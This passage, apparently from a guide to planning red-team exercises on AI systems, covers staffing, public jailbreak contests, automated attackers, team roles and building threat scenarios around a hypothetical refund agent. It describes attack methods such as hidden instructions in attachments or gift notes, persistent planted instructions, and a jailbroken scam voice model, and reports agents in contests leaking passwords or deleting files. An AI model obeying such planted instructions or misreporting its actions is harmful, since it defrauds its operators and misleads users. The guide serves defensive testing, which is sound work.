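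A cheaper study could use the prompts and labelled replies that Chang and colleagues have published. Researchers could remove the labels, show the same mix of good and bad replies to clinicians and engineers separately, and record which errors each person caught and which good replies they wrongly rejected. This would measure how much clinical training helps people recognise a failure, but not whether clinicians provoke failures that engineers wouldn't think to look for.

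## Staffing the exercise

An organisation can use its own staff as testers, bring in outside experts, invite the public or run automated attackers. These sources differ in the knowledge they offer and the level of access planners can safely give them.

| Source | What it knows | Access it can have | What it costs | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal team | The system's design, data and safeguards | Code, logs and unreleased versions | Salaries, and time away from other work | Failures that follow from assumptions shared with the developers |
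| Outside experts | A field, language or kind of attack that the staff don't know | Whatever the contract allows, sometimes an unreleased version | Fees, contracts and time to brief them | Weaknesses in parts of the system they never see |
| The public | Many languages and ways of life; a few people have a rare talent for attack | Usually only a version with safeguards | Prizes, a website and staff to sort the results | Slow, specialised or secret risks |
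| Automated attackers | Attacks and topics that appear in their training data | Any version that planners can isolate | Setting up and computing, then very little per attempt | Unfamiliar attacks, and harms that the judge fails to recognise |

Organisations rarely publish what testers cost. One public figure comes from Microsoft, which paid outsiders over $20 million for 2,531 eligible reports of security flaws in the year to June 2026, according to eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Bug Bounty Payouts Reach $20 Million as Researcher Participation Surges*. That is about $7,900 per report, excluding the wages of the staff who checked them, and it covers flaws in all kinds of software. Ahmad and colleagues warn that smaller organisations may not be able to afford outside red teaming on the scale OpenAI uses.

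### Working from the goals to the team

OpenAI's planners use their open questions about a model and the people who might misuse it to decide which fields matter most, then recruit testers for those fields. For GPT-4, they prioritized the natural sciences, cybersecurity, and the model's ability to act on its own or seek power. For the image generator DALL-E 3, they were more concerned about misleading pictures and biased portrayals, so they needed testers with different experience. Planners may also vary testers' education, age, gender, location and languages. If a field already has a benchmark they trust, they may not need testers for it.

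OpenAI's staff generally draw up the first list of fields to recruit from, because they have seen the early test results and know what the model should be able to do. Outside testers can then narrow the list or add to it. Staff may still fail to invite an expert who could have told them what they had overlooked, so showing the list to a few outsiders before recruiting would help. An artist interviewed for *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2025) advised planners to "look around the room, and ask who is missing". The report, from the research institute Data & Society and a partner organisation, draws on 26 interviews and observation of three public events.

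The bank can choose its six testers in the same way. It wants to find out whether a logged-in customer can extract someone else's data. It could pick two of its own security engineers, who know how the chatbot reaches the database, and two outside specialists in attacking language models. The other two could be a fraud investigator and a call-centre worker who knows how confused or persistent customers talk. A debt adviser would add little here, but the bank would need one for its wider exercise, which covers bad advice on debt.

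### Internal teams and outside experts

An internal team can begin early and test versions that company lawyers would not let outsiders see. Google has two such teams. Its conventional red team attacks the company's networks and software, and its AI red team specialises in attacks on AI. Fabian and Rosenblatt (2026) explain in *How Google Does It* that some attacks on AI first require access to internal systems. The conventional team can break in and gain that access for the AI specialists.

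Both teams may attack only systems that Google's parent company, Alphabet, owns and manages, and they use invented accounts so that they never touch real customers' data. They log everything they do, which protects the testers if anyone questions their actions and lets defenders tell the exercise from a real attack. Afterwards, the testers and defenders discuss what the defenders missed. Fabian and Rosenblatt don't publish results, so nobody outside Google can judge how much the joint work adds. Joint work would still suit the bank, because its chatbot interests a thief mainly as a way into the database it is connected to.

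Staff can know their own system too well. Singh and colleagues found that testers who know little about AI struggle to decide where to begin, while those who know a lot may become complacent and look for familiar kinds of failure. One of the testers in China interviewed for *Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) said that testers who know how the developers trained a model tend to look for flaws that follow from the training, where the developers have already built defences.

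Outsiders are less likely to have these habits, but they may still depend on the developer. An auditor is supposed to have no conflict of interest with the organisation it audits. A red team usually wants to help the organisation improve, so Singh and colleagues put more weight on "independence of mind", which lets testers reach unwelcome conclusions. A consultant who hopes for another contract has a reason to be lenient. One of their interviewees wanted governments and foundations, rather than developers, to pay testers.

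Microsoft has tried something in between. Its External Red Team Alliance, announced in July 2026, has two parts, according to the company's *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*. The first is funding for 18 university labs on six continents, with no conditions on what they study. A University of Washington lab received $25,000 (Pistorius, 2026, *Professor Emily Tseng's lab receives support through Microsoft's new AI safety initiative*), and NYU (2026) announced a gift of the same size. If every lab received that amount, the total would be $450,000. The second part is a network of specialists who can join Microsoft's exercises when its staff lack a language, regional knowledge or a technical skill.

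Only the second part supplies testers. The gifts support independent research, though $25,000 would not pay a researcher for long. The specialists' independence will depend on who pays them and whether they may publish what they find, and the announcement specifies neither.

### Opening the exercise to the public

A public contest can attract testers that recruiters would not think to approach. Gray Swan, an AI security company, opened a contest website in 2024, and the site's best performer was a lawyer from Melbourne, according to Kahn (2026) in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*.

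The company's 2025 contest with a $171,800 prize pool asked people to make AI agents break their rules, for example by posting passwords on social media or erasing a user's files. It ran for about four weeks, with new tasks every week, and contestants did not know which company had made each model. Zou's *Current State of AI Agent Security* reports that contestants attacked 50 agents from 10 developers and produced 60,000 violations.

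Zou reports an attack success rate of 100%, which presumably means that every agent failed at some point, but also reports one violation for every 25 chats. An owner should know both figures, because a determined attacker can keep trying after 24 failures. Between 15% and 50% of the attacks also worked on other models, so a finding about one company's agent may be a useful warning to other companies.

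In a later contest, 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models, an average of almost 600 per person. They had to hijack an agent without its user noticing, and no model resisted every attack (Dziemian, 2026, *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*). OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, the UK AI Security Institute and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), helped design the contest, and staff from all five co-wrote the paper on the results (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). Their involvement probably makes it more likely that the flaws will be fixed, but it also means that AI developers helped design and report a test of their own industry.

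Gray Swan relaunched its site in October 2026 with a $300,000 contest sponsored by Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. Contestants used prompt injections, which they could hide in web pages or forum posts. The rules required a person to operate every agent under test, and the organisers would ban anyone who ignored a misbehaving agent.

Matt Fredrikson, the company's chief executive, told Kahn that fewer people are now both able and willing to do this work. In 2024, contestants could break some chatbots within minutes and the best-defended ones usually within about a day. Models have become more robust since then, and setting up an attack on an agent takes more technical skill. The site's community of about 15,000 has not shrunk, but Fredrikson said keeping members interested has taken a lot of work. The new site therefore offers beginners' exercises, training certificates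 and a way for top performers to join tests for clients.

Gray Swan's public site has only models with safeguards. The company sometimes tests models without them in private contests, where it vets the participants and has them sign non-disclosure agreements. An open contest is therefore a good way to test safeguards, but it doesn't reliably measure what a model could do without them.

Even an open contest reaches only some people. Amari, a community college student who took part in the DEF CON exercise, told Singh and colleagues that many people in their community had never heard of it. Zuri, another student who took part, welcomed the chance to change who has power over AI but worried that companies were collecting participants' data. At a public event in Tulsa, one participant thought the organisers had given beginners far too much at once. Singh and colleagues also point out that companies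 usually invite the public to test a system only after building it, when it is too late for the public to influence what they build.

Some professionals have the opposite complaint, and one told Singh and colleagues that developers use people with no training in testing and then treat the results as valid. This criticism is fair if the objective requires technical skill, as the bank's does, but less convincing if the objective concerns how well a model answers questions about a place or a culture. One DEF CON participant exposed a gap simply by asking about a small town in India, which the model could describe only in general terms.

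### Automated attackers

In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022), Perez and colleagues had one language model write test questions for a chatbot and used another program to pick out the offensive replies. They found tens of thousands, far more than a small team could have found by hand. Many later automated attackers also keep the attempts that work and rewrite them.

A program can make thousands of attempts that all resemble one another. In *PersonaTeaming*, Deng, Jha and colleagues (2026) tried to increase the variety with a method first released in 2025. They added personas to RainbowPlus, an existing attack program that rewrites harmful requests according to a type of harm and a style of attack. Each persona is a short description of an imaginary person whose background shapes the rewriting. Some personas were fixed, while the program generated others to suit each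 request. The table gives averages over six target models. A higher variety score means the attacks repeat fewer words.

| Persona | Attack success rate | Variety score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.3% | 0.592 |
| Political strategist | about 21% | 0.553 |
| Historical revisionist | 25.7% | 0.580 |
| Stay-at-home mother | 14.3% | 0.565 |
| Yoga instructor | 13.3% | 0.633 |
| Experts invented for each request | 22.3% | 0.632 |
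| Ordinary users invented for each request | 16.0% | 0.670 |

Personas with a motive and relevant skills raised the success rate, while most ordinary users added variety. The invented experts did well on both measures. But two attacks can use different words and still exploit the same weakness, so the variety score may overstate how many kinds of failure the program could find. GPT-4o wrote the attacks, judged the replies and served as one of the six targets, so its peculiarities could have affected every stage of the results. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that the personas can be stereotypes and fall well short of real experience.

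Eleven people who test AI systems professionally also tried the tool and were asked to write their own personas. Ten wrote about themselves at least once. They were more reluctant to pursue harmful content when writing as "I" than when writing about an invented character. The attacks the tool produced from their personas surprised all of them, and some took ideas even from unrealistic attacks. The study can't show how much the tool improved their work, because everyone worked unaided for ten minutes first and used the personas last, for thirty minutes. Practice and extra time could explain any gain.

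Attackers that learn from success can become less varied. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) trained one small model to attack another while the second learned to refuse. The attacker earned a reward only when an attack worked. In each of three runs, Tava updated the attacker 24 times over 12 rounds, then tested it against the original version of the defender.

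| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| First attempts that succeeded | 0% to 4% | 58% to 85% |
| Variety among attacks on the same topic, compared with the start | 100% | 61% to 63% |

The attacker came to rely on requests presented as fiction or hypothetical questions, which made up 14% of its successes early in training and 63% at the end. In two of the runs, variety rose before it fell, so a shorter experiment could have missed the decline.

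Some of the loss may be due to Tava's measure of variety, which used a language model to compare the attacks' meanings. The attacks grew longer during training, and longer texts tend to look more alike on this measure. When Tava compared attacks of similar length, the loss was 28% to 32%. The exact figures may not apply elsewhere, because all the attacks were single messages and Tava ended the training partly for budget reasons after seeing interim results. The general pattern is plausible, though, because rewarding a program only for success does not encourage it to find a second method once the first one works. Perez and colleagues found a similar trade-off in 2022.

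Developers can reduce the problem by also rewarding attacks that differ from earlier ones, as several research groups have tried. Planners who buy a finished tool can run several different attackers and count the kinds of failure each one finds.

### What people still add

Planners should consider AI agents as well as people for technical attacks. Specially built agents outperformed most security professionals in a December 2025 study by Stanford and Gray Swan, according to Gray Swan's *Latest News*.

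Ahmad and colleagues point out that people are still useful for testing new abilities and new uses of a model, which may not have a reliable benchmark yet. Human testers can also recognise harms that depend on a place or a profession, and their findings can serve as starting examples for an automated attacker. One tester interviewed by Ren and colleagues argued that experts have to supply the first examples in any new field. Eleven of the interviewees had high hopes for automated tools but did not rely on those available, which some described as inaccurate or unsuited to their needs. Tools have probably improved since those interviews.

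Judging a model's answers is also becoming harder for people. Ahmad and colleagues expect that as models become more capable, testers will need more knowledge to tell whether an answer is dangerous. An organisation may therefore need fewer people to write attacks and more specialists to assess the results.

At the bank, an automated attacker could try thousands of differently worded requests overnight. The six testers could spend their days studying how the chatbot decides whose account to open and following up on any odd replies from the night before.

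### The roles a team needs

An exercise also needs people who don't attack anything. The bank might fill the roles like this:

| Role | Task | Who could do it at the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Lead | Assigns the work, keeps to the objective and reports the results | A security manager who is not responsible for the June launch |
| Attackers | Try to make the chatbot reveal another customer's data | The six testers |
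| Subject experts | Suggest realistic cases and explain what would cause harm | The fraud investigator and the call-centre worker, who also attack |
| Judges | Decide whether each result meets the agreed definition of a failure | A privacy officer and an engineer who took no part in the attacks |
| System expert | Sets up the test accounts and explains unexpected behaviour | One of the chatbot's developers |
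| Person with authority to stop | Halts the exercise if it could cause real harm | A senior risk manager, with a named deputy |

One person can fill several roles in a small exercise, but attackers should not make the final judgment on their own results. Similarly, a developer serving as the system expert can tell testers that a strange reply came from a broken test account, but should not tell them which attacks are worth trying.

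The person with authority to stop the exercise must be reachable whenever testing is under way, including overnight if an automated attacker is running. The grounds for stopping should be written down before the exercise begins. For the bank, these could be that real customer data appears, the testing disrupts the live service, or a tester is in distress, but they should not include an embarrassing result.

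### When the organisation gets in the way

Managers sometimes stop an exercise because they dislike the results. Ren and colleagues interviewed 17 people who carried out, managed or studied red teaming in China, and grouped the obstacles the interviewees described into resistance, inertia and "mediocracy".

Red teams often meet resistance because testing comes late. Eleven interviewees said testing began after developers had built the software, and four said it sometimes began just before release, when serious findings are expensive to fix. One team found that it could enter the internal systems of a weather prediction product and pause its sensors. The company's leaders were furious and ordered the team to stop the attacks. At another company, a manager hinted on the fifth day of testing that the team should let the defenders win to avoid trouble later.

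Testing stagnates when testers rely on familiar attacks, work too closely with the developers, or substitute an expert's opinion for users'. One company asked psychologists to help with a therapy chatbot. Their questionnaires were sound, but users often found the questions confusing or annoying when a chatbot asked them. Planners can easily overlook this limitation of subject experts, who may know the field well without knowing how people behave with the product.

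Ren and colleagues use "mediocracy" to mean doing only what regulators demand. One outside expert tested a government chatbot against a list of four to five thousand sensitive words, a method that would miss harmful answers written in ordinary language. An engineer at an online retailer said the company did not want to be the worst in its industry on safety but was content to be second worst.

Testers may also lack the standing to resist pressure. On one government project, six junior testers faced seventeen senior engineers. Another red team was made up of four part-time interns.

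The study had few interviewees, some of them recruited through other interviewees, so it can't show how common these problems are. Many of the examples also rest on one person's account. But in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia and Oguine (2026) interviewed 22 people who create or evaluate red-teaming data and found a related weakness. Those practitioners tended to overlook who would use a system, in what setting and for what kind of interaction.

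Ren and colleagues recommend starting red teaming earlier and basing it on research with users. The bank could also have the lead report to someone who won't be blamed if the launch slips, and require written reasons for any decision to halt the exercise.

### Contracts, legal protection and security clearance

Outside testers often work on short contracts with no employment benefits. An academic who had tested models for several companies told Singh and colleagues that this suited someone with a salary from elsewhere, but acknowledged that it could be different for people who depend on the work for their income. Ahmad and colleagues warn that early access to a model can give a tester an unfair advantage in research or business, so contracts should limit how testers may use that access.

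Confidentiality agreements can discourage testers from reporting problems. Developers want these agreements before sharing unfinished models, and many testers accept that. But some testers told Singh and colleagues that they had not told the company that hired them about a safety issue, because reporting it might have prevented them from discussing it publicly later. A contract can avoid this by listing what testers may publish and when. Companies also rarely told outside testers which problems they had fixed. A short report on the fixes would take little effort and might make testers more willing to return.

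Testers without permission run a legal risk. Singh and colleagues wrote in 2025 that US law did not protect people who test AI models in good faith, and that companies could suspend their accounts or sue them for breaking the terms of service. Testers in an authorised exercise should have written permission that names the systems, dates and methods. The bank can give permission only for what it controls. Since it buys its model from a supplier, it should check whether it needs the supplier's consent too.

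Some exercises also require security clearance. For example, testers may need classified information to judge whether an answer about nuclear weapons is accurate, and most companies have few people cleared to see it. Companies can work with a government body to fill this gap. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* (2026) describes partnerships with CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute alongside evaluations focused on national security. Requiring clearance shrinks the pool of testers and can prevent outsiders from checking the results, so planners should require it only for the parts of an exercise that need it.

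### Exposure to disturbing material

Many testers have to read or look at disturbing material. Ren and colleagues found that most of their interviewees' companies offered no formal psychological support, and that testers relied on one another or coped alone. The strain was worst for those who dealt with images and video. In the South Korean study of prejudice against regional graduates, testers' measured distress also rose sharply during the task.

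The burden is not always shared evenly. One woman told Ren and colleagues that her company had gradually moved the review of AI-generated pornography from men to women. Some of the men had said the work affected their health or private lives, and managers thought women were less likely to quit.

Ahmad and colleagues recommend informed consent, fair pay and access to mental health support. Planners can also keep sessions short, blur images until a tester needs to see them, and rotate the worst tasks. The lead should record who does which tasks so that the same people don't always get the worst ones. Testers should be able to refuse a task without losing pay or standing.

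Automation can spare testers only some of this exposure, because filters for violent or sexual images usually have to learn from examples that someone has looked at and labeled.

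## Building a realistic threat scenario

A threat scenario gives testers a particular attacker to play. Testers told only to attack a system have to imagine the attacker themselves, and each will imagine someone different. One may spend the day on encoded messages that only a specialist would think of, while another writes angry complaints.

A hypothetical online shop sells outdoor clothing. Its AI customer-service agent reads email, looks up orders and can issue refunds of up to $50 without approval. The shop wants to raise this limit to $150 and needs to know what could go wrong.

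### From an actor to evidence of success

Google's AI red team begins an exercise by defining the attacker, the attacker's capabilities and their goals, according to Fabian and Rosenblatt. It then works out which steps that person would need to take. The shop's planners choose a petty fraudster who works alone, and they fix four things about this person:

- Skill: cannot program, but can use a public chatbot to write emails and alter photographs.
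- Money: $300, enough to place a few real orders.
- Access: an email account and the shop's website, with no stolen passwords and no accomplice on the staff.
- Patience: two weeks and at most 100 emails.

Each limit rules out some attacks. A limit on money, for example, stops a tester from placing hundreds of orders until one false claim is accepted. Patience is easy to forget, but it can decide the result. Suppose each email to the shop independently had a 4% chance of working, roughly the rate per chat in Gray Swan's 2025 contest. Someone who gave up after ten emails would succeed about 34% of the time (1 − 0.96^10), while someone who sent 100 would succeed about 98% of the time.

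The next step is to choose a goal that the actor would want. The fraudster wants to keep the goods and get the money back. The shop sends refunds only to the card that paid, so the fraudster must buy something first. The $300 pays for two orders of $150, and the refunds pay for the next two. If each delivery takes a few days, the fraudster can complete about four rounds in two weeks, or $1,200 worth of clothing. Testers can ignore anything that doesn't serve this goal, such as getting the agent to write a rude poem.

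The planners then list every place where an outsider's words can reach the agent. Emails and attachments are obvious, but the agent also reads the gift notes that customers type at checkout and the courier's tracking page. Other routes into the system bypass the model, such as guessing a customer's password or persuading the employee who approves larger refunds. This fraudster has no stolen passwords, so the planners leave password attacks for another scenario.

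The course of action needs branches, because a real fraudster would react to the agent's replies.

| Move | If it works | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Claim that a delivered parcel never arrived | Repeat it with the second order, to see whether the agent notices | Go to move 2 |
| 2. Claim that the goods were damaged and send an altered photo | Try to keep the goods as well | Go to move 3 |
| 3. Hide an instruction to the agent in an attachment or gift note | Check whether it affects later emails too | Go to move 4 |
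| 4. Get the agent to recommend the refund to a member of staff | Record a partial success | Try new versions of any move, up to 100 emails |

The first two moves are ordinary lies that also work on people, so the planners should check how often the shop's staff accepted such claims in the past. If the staff were fooled as often as the agent, the agent has not made fraud easier, although it may have made fraud faster.

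The planners also identify the harm and who would bear it. The shop would lose up to $1,200 to this one fraudster, but the refund limit does not cap its total losses. If 200 people read about the trick online and each used it once on a $150 order, the shop would lose $30,000. Honest customers would also be harmed if the shop responded by demanding more proof from everyone.

Finally, the planners define a successful attack as one where the payment system records a refund for an order that the courier delivered and nobody returned. A message promising a refund is not enough, since a model can claim to have done something it hasn't. The testers should also send some claims about parcels that the test data lists as missing, because an agent that refuses every refund would stop the fraudster but also fail customers with valid claims.

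Planners can take these steps in a different order. Japan's AI Safety Institute, for instance, has red teams develop risk scenarios before attack scenarios, so the teams consider the harm before the method of attack.

### Microsoft's scheme for describing threats

Bullwinkel and colleagues describe Microsoft's red-team operations under five headings. The system is the model or application under test. The actor is the person the testers imitate. The techniques are what the testers do, from the broad stages of an attack down to the steps needed to reproduce it. The weakness is the flaw that makes the attack possible, and the impact is the harm that follows. The table describes two of Microsoft's case studies and the refund agent under the same headings.

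| | Automated scam | User in distress | Refund fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | An advanced language model | A chatbot based on a language model | The shop's agent, with its inbox, order records and refund tool |
| Actor | A scammer | A distressed user | A petty fraudster |
| Techniques | A jailbreak, with speech software added | An ordinary conversation over several turns | False claims, altered photos and hidden instructions |
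| Weakness | Insufficient safety training | Poor safety training | Suspected: the agent believes what customers write |
| Impact | People are persuaded to fall for a scam | Harm to the user's mental health | Lost goods and money |

For the telephone scam, Microsoft's testers first assured the model that nobody would be harmed and told it about persuasion tactics. The working system showed that a scammer could build something similar from available parts. Bullwinkel and colleagues present it as a proof of concept, and it does not show how many people would be fooled.

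In the other case, testers played a user who expresses depressive thoughts or an intention to self-harm.

Microsoft's headings work better for recording an operation than for planning one. They have no separate place for the actor's budget or patience, or for the evidence that would count as success. Planners can also only guess at the weakness before testing.

### Scenarios without an attacker

A customer-service system can harm people who use it honestly, and the company may have to pay for that harm. Promptfoo's *OWASP Red Teaming* gives the example of Air Canada, which had to compensate a customer after its chatbot gave him wrong advice.

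The shop could write a scenario about a customer who has lost her job. She emails late at night to say that she can't pay her rent unless her refund arrives and that she sees no way out. The planners still describe an actor, but her state of mind and what she knows about the refund rules matter more than her skill or money. The branches cover what she might say next if the reply is kind, cold or false.

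Testers should not use tricks such as jailbreaks in this scenario, because they would learn how the agent treats an attacker rather than an ordinary customer. They also need a subject expert to help define failure. For example, the agent might ignore the customer's last remark, promise money that the shop won't pay or fail to pass the message to a person.

### Learning from real misuse

The shop's records of disputed refunds are probably its best source of realistic detail, because they show what customers already try. Planners can read about AI misuse in the reports that developers publish after banning accounts.

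OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations*, from October 2026, covers one Russian and one Iranian influence campaign. The Russian operators secretly controlled a research centre in Latin America, using an invented leader called Mia Clark. They also spread fake recordings, including one in which a supposed employee of Bolivia's state water company said the government was about to cut off water to La Paz. The government denied the claim, as Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media*.

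Much of the campaign did not depend on AI. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that local employees, who apparently did not know they were working for Russians, produced much of the centre's published research themselves. The operators also used ChatGPT for office work, such as updating their bosses, according to Huo (2026) in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*. Some of these updates discussed pay, hiring and dismissals.

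The Iranian operators invented at least seven journalists and placed almost 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, though the articles often drew few comments. OpenAI rates the impact of such campaigns from 1 to 6, and few had previously scored above 2. It gave the Russian campaign a 5 and the Iranian one a 4.

A realistic scenario would spread the campaign over many harmless-looking requests and test whether the developer's monitoring connects them. A model has no obvious reason to refuse a request to tidy up a staff report, for example. A scenario writer working only from imagination might ask testers to get propaganda out of a model, which would test only part of what these operators did.

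OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) says that attackers typically combine AI with websites and social media accounts, and may use several AI models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a fake dating agency that targeted young men in Indonesia. The scammers wrote some prompts by hand and also used an automated chatbot, whereas Microsoft's demonstration automated the whole conversation. A scenario based on the real scam would include a person who can take over when the chatbot makes a mistake.

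Misuse reports cover only the people a company has caught and chosen to write about. The most careful attackers are probably missing, so planners should not treat the methods in these reports as the limit of what attackers can do.

### Using the MITRE ATLAS catalogue

MITRE, a US nonprofit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. The catalogue groups techniques under tactics, which are the attacker's aims at each stage, such as gaining access to a model. The May 2026 release had about 101 techniques under 16 tactics, according to CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS*.

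MITRE also grades the evidence for each technique, which helps planners judge whether a scenario is realistic. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines three grades:

| Grade | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Feasible | The technique has worked in research |
| Demonstrated | It has worked in a red-team exercise or demonstration on a realistic system |
| Realized | An attacker has used it in a real incident |

The shop's planners could limit the petty fraudster to realized techniques and allow a better-funded criminal to use demonstrated ones. The grades don't measure how often a technique is used, though, because one incident is enough to make it "realized".

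ATLAS can also help planners find steps that several attacks share. OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant that clears its user's inbox and sends emails (MITRE, 2026), closely resembles the refund agent. MITRE mapped attacks on OpenClaw to ATLAS and identified techniques that attackers depend on. At the shop, the first three moves all depend on the agent using its refund tool. A check at that point, such as comparing each claim with the courier's record, could stop some of the lies and hidden instructions.

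*MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes work on playbooks that would let defenders replay attacks automatically. The first scenarios include prompt injection against an organisation's chatbot, and users can choose which model to test. The shop could then repeat a scenario whenever its supplier changes the model.

ATLAS covers attacks on AI, so planners may need other catalogues for the rest of a scenario. MITRE's ATT&CK describes attacks on conventional computer systems. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), ATT&CK gained AI-related techniques in October, along with an entry on an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure. For the false claims about parcels, the shop could consult MITRE's Fight Fraud Framework, which describes how fraudsters behave, according to MITRE's *Blog Posts*.

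### OWASP's eight phases

The software security nonprofit OWASP published version 1.0 of its red-teaming manual in October 2026. OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026) divides an exercise into eight phases. NeuralTrust (2026), a security company that contributed to the manual, described the contents of each phase when the draft was open for comment. Applied to the refund agent, they might look like this:

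| Phase | What the team does |
|---|---|
| Planning | Agrees on the objective, the testers and the rules of engagement |
| Reconnaissance | Learns how the agent behaves from public information and its replies |
| Attack surface mapping | Lists the inbox, attachments, gift notes and tracking page, with the safeguards on each |
| Exploitation | Acts out the fraudster's moves |
| Persistence | Checks whether a planted instruction survives into later conversations |
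| Impact assessment | Adds up the refunds and any customer data exposed |
| Reporting | Records how often each move worked, in a form that others can reproduce |
| Remediation | Repairs the flaws and turns successful attacks into tests for later versions |

Planners can write most of a scenario during the first three phases, then revise it as the testers learn more. People used to chatbots that forget each conversation can easily overlook the persistence phase. If the refund agent keeps notes between emails, one hidden instruction could affect the next hundred customers. The phases fit a fraudster better than they fit the customer who has lost her job, who isn't trying to exploit anything.

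### How European finance separates writers from attackers

TIBER-EU is the European Central Bank's framework for testing the computer security of banks and other financial firms. It has a well-developed method for writing scenarios, although it was not designed for AI. ECB (2025) sets out the process, and the ECB's *TIBER-EU Targeted Threat Intelligence Report Guidance* (2025) explains how to write the scenarios.

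The firm first lists its critical functions, such as taking deposits, and the systems that support them. For each system it sets at least one "flag", a goal for the testers such as reaching confidential data. An outside threat intelligence provider then studies the firm and its likely attackers, which usually takes four to six weeks. The provider ranks the attackers by intent and capability, gives evidence for their motives and explains why it has excluded others.

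The provider normally drafts at least six outline scenarios, and the firm chooses at least three. Together, the chosen scenarios must cover a loss of service, corrupted data and leaked information. A separate team of testers carries them out on the firm's live systems without the defenders' knowledge. The testers may change course if a planned attack fails. The ECB intends the test to reveal strengths and weaknesses the firm can learn from, so the firm does not pass or fail.

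AI exercises could also have different people write the scenarios and carry out the attacks. Testers who write their own scenarios may choose ones that suit their favourite techniques, or skip attacks they find dull. At the shop, a fraud analyst and someone who handles complaints could write the scenarios for the testers to act out. The written reasons for excluding an attacker would help outsiders see what the exercise did not test.

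The ECB acknowledges that the method is limited because real attackers may prepare for months and ignore the law, and the provider can do neither. The firm therefore gives the provider information that would be hard to obtain legally in the time available. The shop could similarly give testers the agent's refund rules so that they don't spend days working them out. This help should be noted in the results, since a real fraudster would have to discover the rules.

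Small companies won't be able to afford the full TIBER-EU process, and its focus on attackers leaves out distressed or misinformed customers. But these companies can still write a longlist of scenarios. Six outlines take a few hours to write and make the team less likely to settle on its first idea.

### Ranking three scenarios

The shop can't test every scenario on its longlist in equal depth. A common way to choose is to multiply each scenario's likelihood by its severity. OWASP's AI Exchange, a guide to AI security, also bases risk evaluation on estimates of both.

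The planners compare the refund fraud with two other scenarios. In one, the agent wrongly tells honest customers that they have missed the refund deadline. In the other, a man poses as his former partner and gets the agent to reveal her new address, which she has kept from him because he was violent. For each scenario, the planners estimate the cost of a case and give low, middle and high guesses of the number of cases per year.

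| Scenario | Cost per case | Cases per year (low, middle, high) | Yearly cost at the middle guess | Average yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund fraud | $150 | 50, 100, 200 | $15,000 | $17,500 |
| Wrong deadline | $40 | 200, 300, 400 | $12,000 | $12,000 |
| Address leak | $500,000 | 0.002, 0.02, 0.2 | $10,000 | $37,000 |

Refund fraud ranks first and the address leak last by the middle guesses. But the planners are much less sure about the leak, and their high guess for it is a hundred times the low one. If they treat all three guesses as equally likely, the average is 0.074 cases per year, and the expected cost rises to $37,000. The leak moves from last place to first, although the middle guess hasn't changed, because the high guess raises the average far more than the low one reduces it.

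The planners can see why they are so unsure by splitting the likelihood into how often someone tries this and how often the agent gives in. They expect a violent former partner to try it about once in five years. They have little idea whether the agent would give in 1%, 10% or 100% of the time, and these three rates produce the three guesses in the table. An exercise can provide evidence about how the agent responds, but not about how often such men write to the shop.

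If testers made 60 varied attempts and never got the address, the true success rate would probably be below 5%, assuming their attempts resembled real ones. The expected cost would then be at most about $5,000 per year, and the leak would return to last place. If half the attempts succeeded, the expected cost would be $50,000 per year. A day or two of testing could therefore change the ranking, so this scenario is worth testing early.

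The $500,000 is only a crude way to represent danger to a person's life. The shop may reasonably refuse to weigh that danger against the cost of refunds, and test the address leak whatever the result of the calculation. Scoring the severity of failures that testers have found is a separate task.

### Threats that no record contains

Scenarios based on past incidents can miss new threats. This is a serious problem for AI because, as Fabian and Rosenblatt write, real attacks have so far been rare, whereas conventional security teams can draw on a long history of breaches. Catalogues of attack techniques also change quickly. MITRE's ATLAS had 66 techniques in September 2025 and about 101 the following May, so a team using the older version would have missed about a third of the later entries. Some of those may be old attacks that MITRE had only just recorded, but the team would still have missed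 them.

The ECB tells scenario writers to consider what an attacker will do next, and not to rely on historical data alone. A firm may also choose to include a "scenario X", based on a threat that has not yet appeared. The ECB allows only one per test, presumably so that speculation doesn't displace threats backed by evidence. Google's team uses current research to separate attacks that are practical now from those that are still too theoretical.

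A scenario X still covers only what its writer can imagine, so planners should also set aside time for free exploration. With ten days of testing, the shop might spend seven on the evidence-based scenarios, one on a scenario X and two on whatever the testers find interesting. No study has established the best split. A new kind of product probably deserves more exploration than a familiar one, because it has fewer recorded incidents.

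Testers left to themselves often return to familiar topics, so planners can ask them to drop one assumption from an existing scenario. The petty fraudster, for example, stops after 100 emails because writing them is tedious. A fraudster with an AI agent could send thousands from different addresses, adjusting each one based on the shop's earlier replies. If this works in testing, the shop can add it to the next round as a full scenario, with its own limits and evidence of success.

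## Making the test conditions realistic

A fraudster who uses an AI agent to send thousands of emails is a realistic threat, but the shop could still test it under unrealistic conditions. The planners could paste the emails into a chat window with the bare model, or send them to a copy of the whole system filled with invented orders or to the live inbox. An email that fails in one of these settings may work in another.

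The table lists the main shortcuts and how each can mislead. Safeguards appear twice because neither setting is right for every purpose.

| Shortcut | What it hides | What it can exaggerate |
|---|---|---|
| Bare model | Failures that need tools, data or memory, such as a wrongly paid refund | Weaknesses that a filter or payment check would catch |
| Safeguards off | Whether the safeguards work | What an ordinary user could get the model to do |
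| Safeguards on | What the model can do for someone who gets past them | How limited the model's abilities are |
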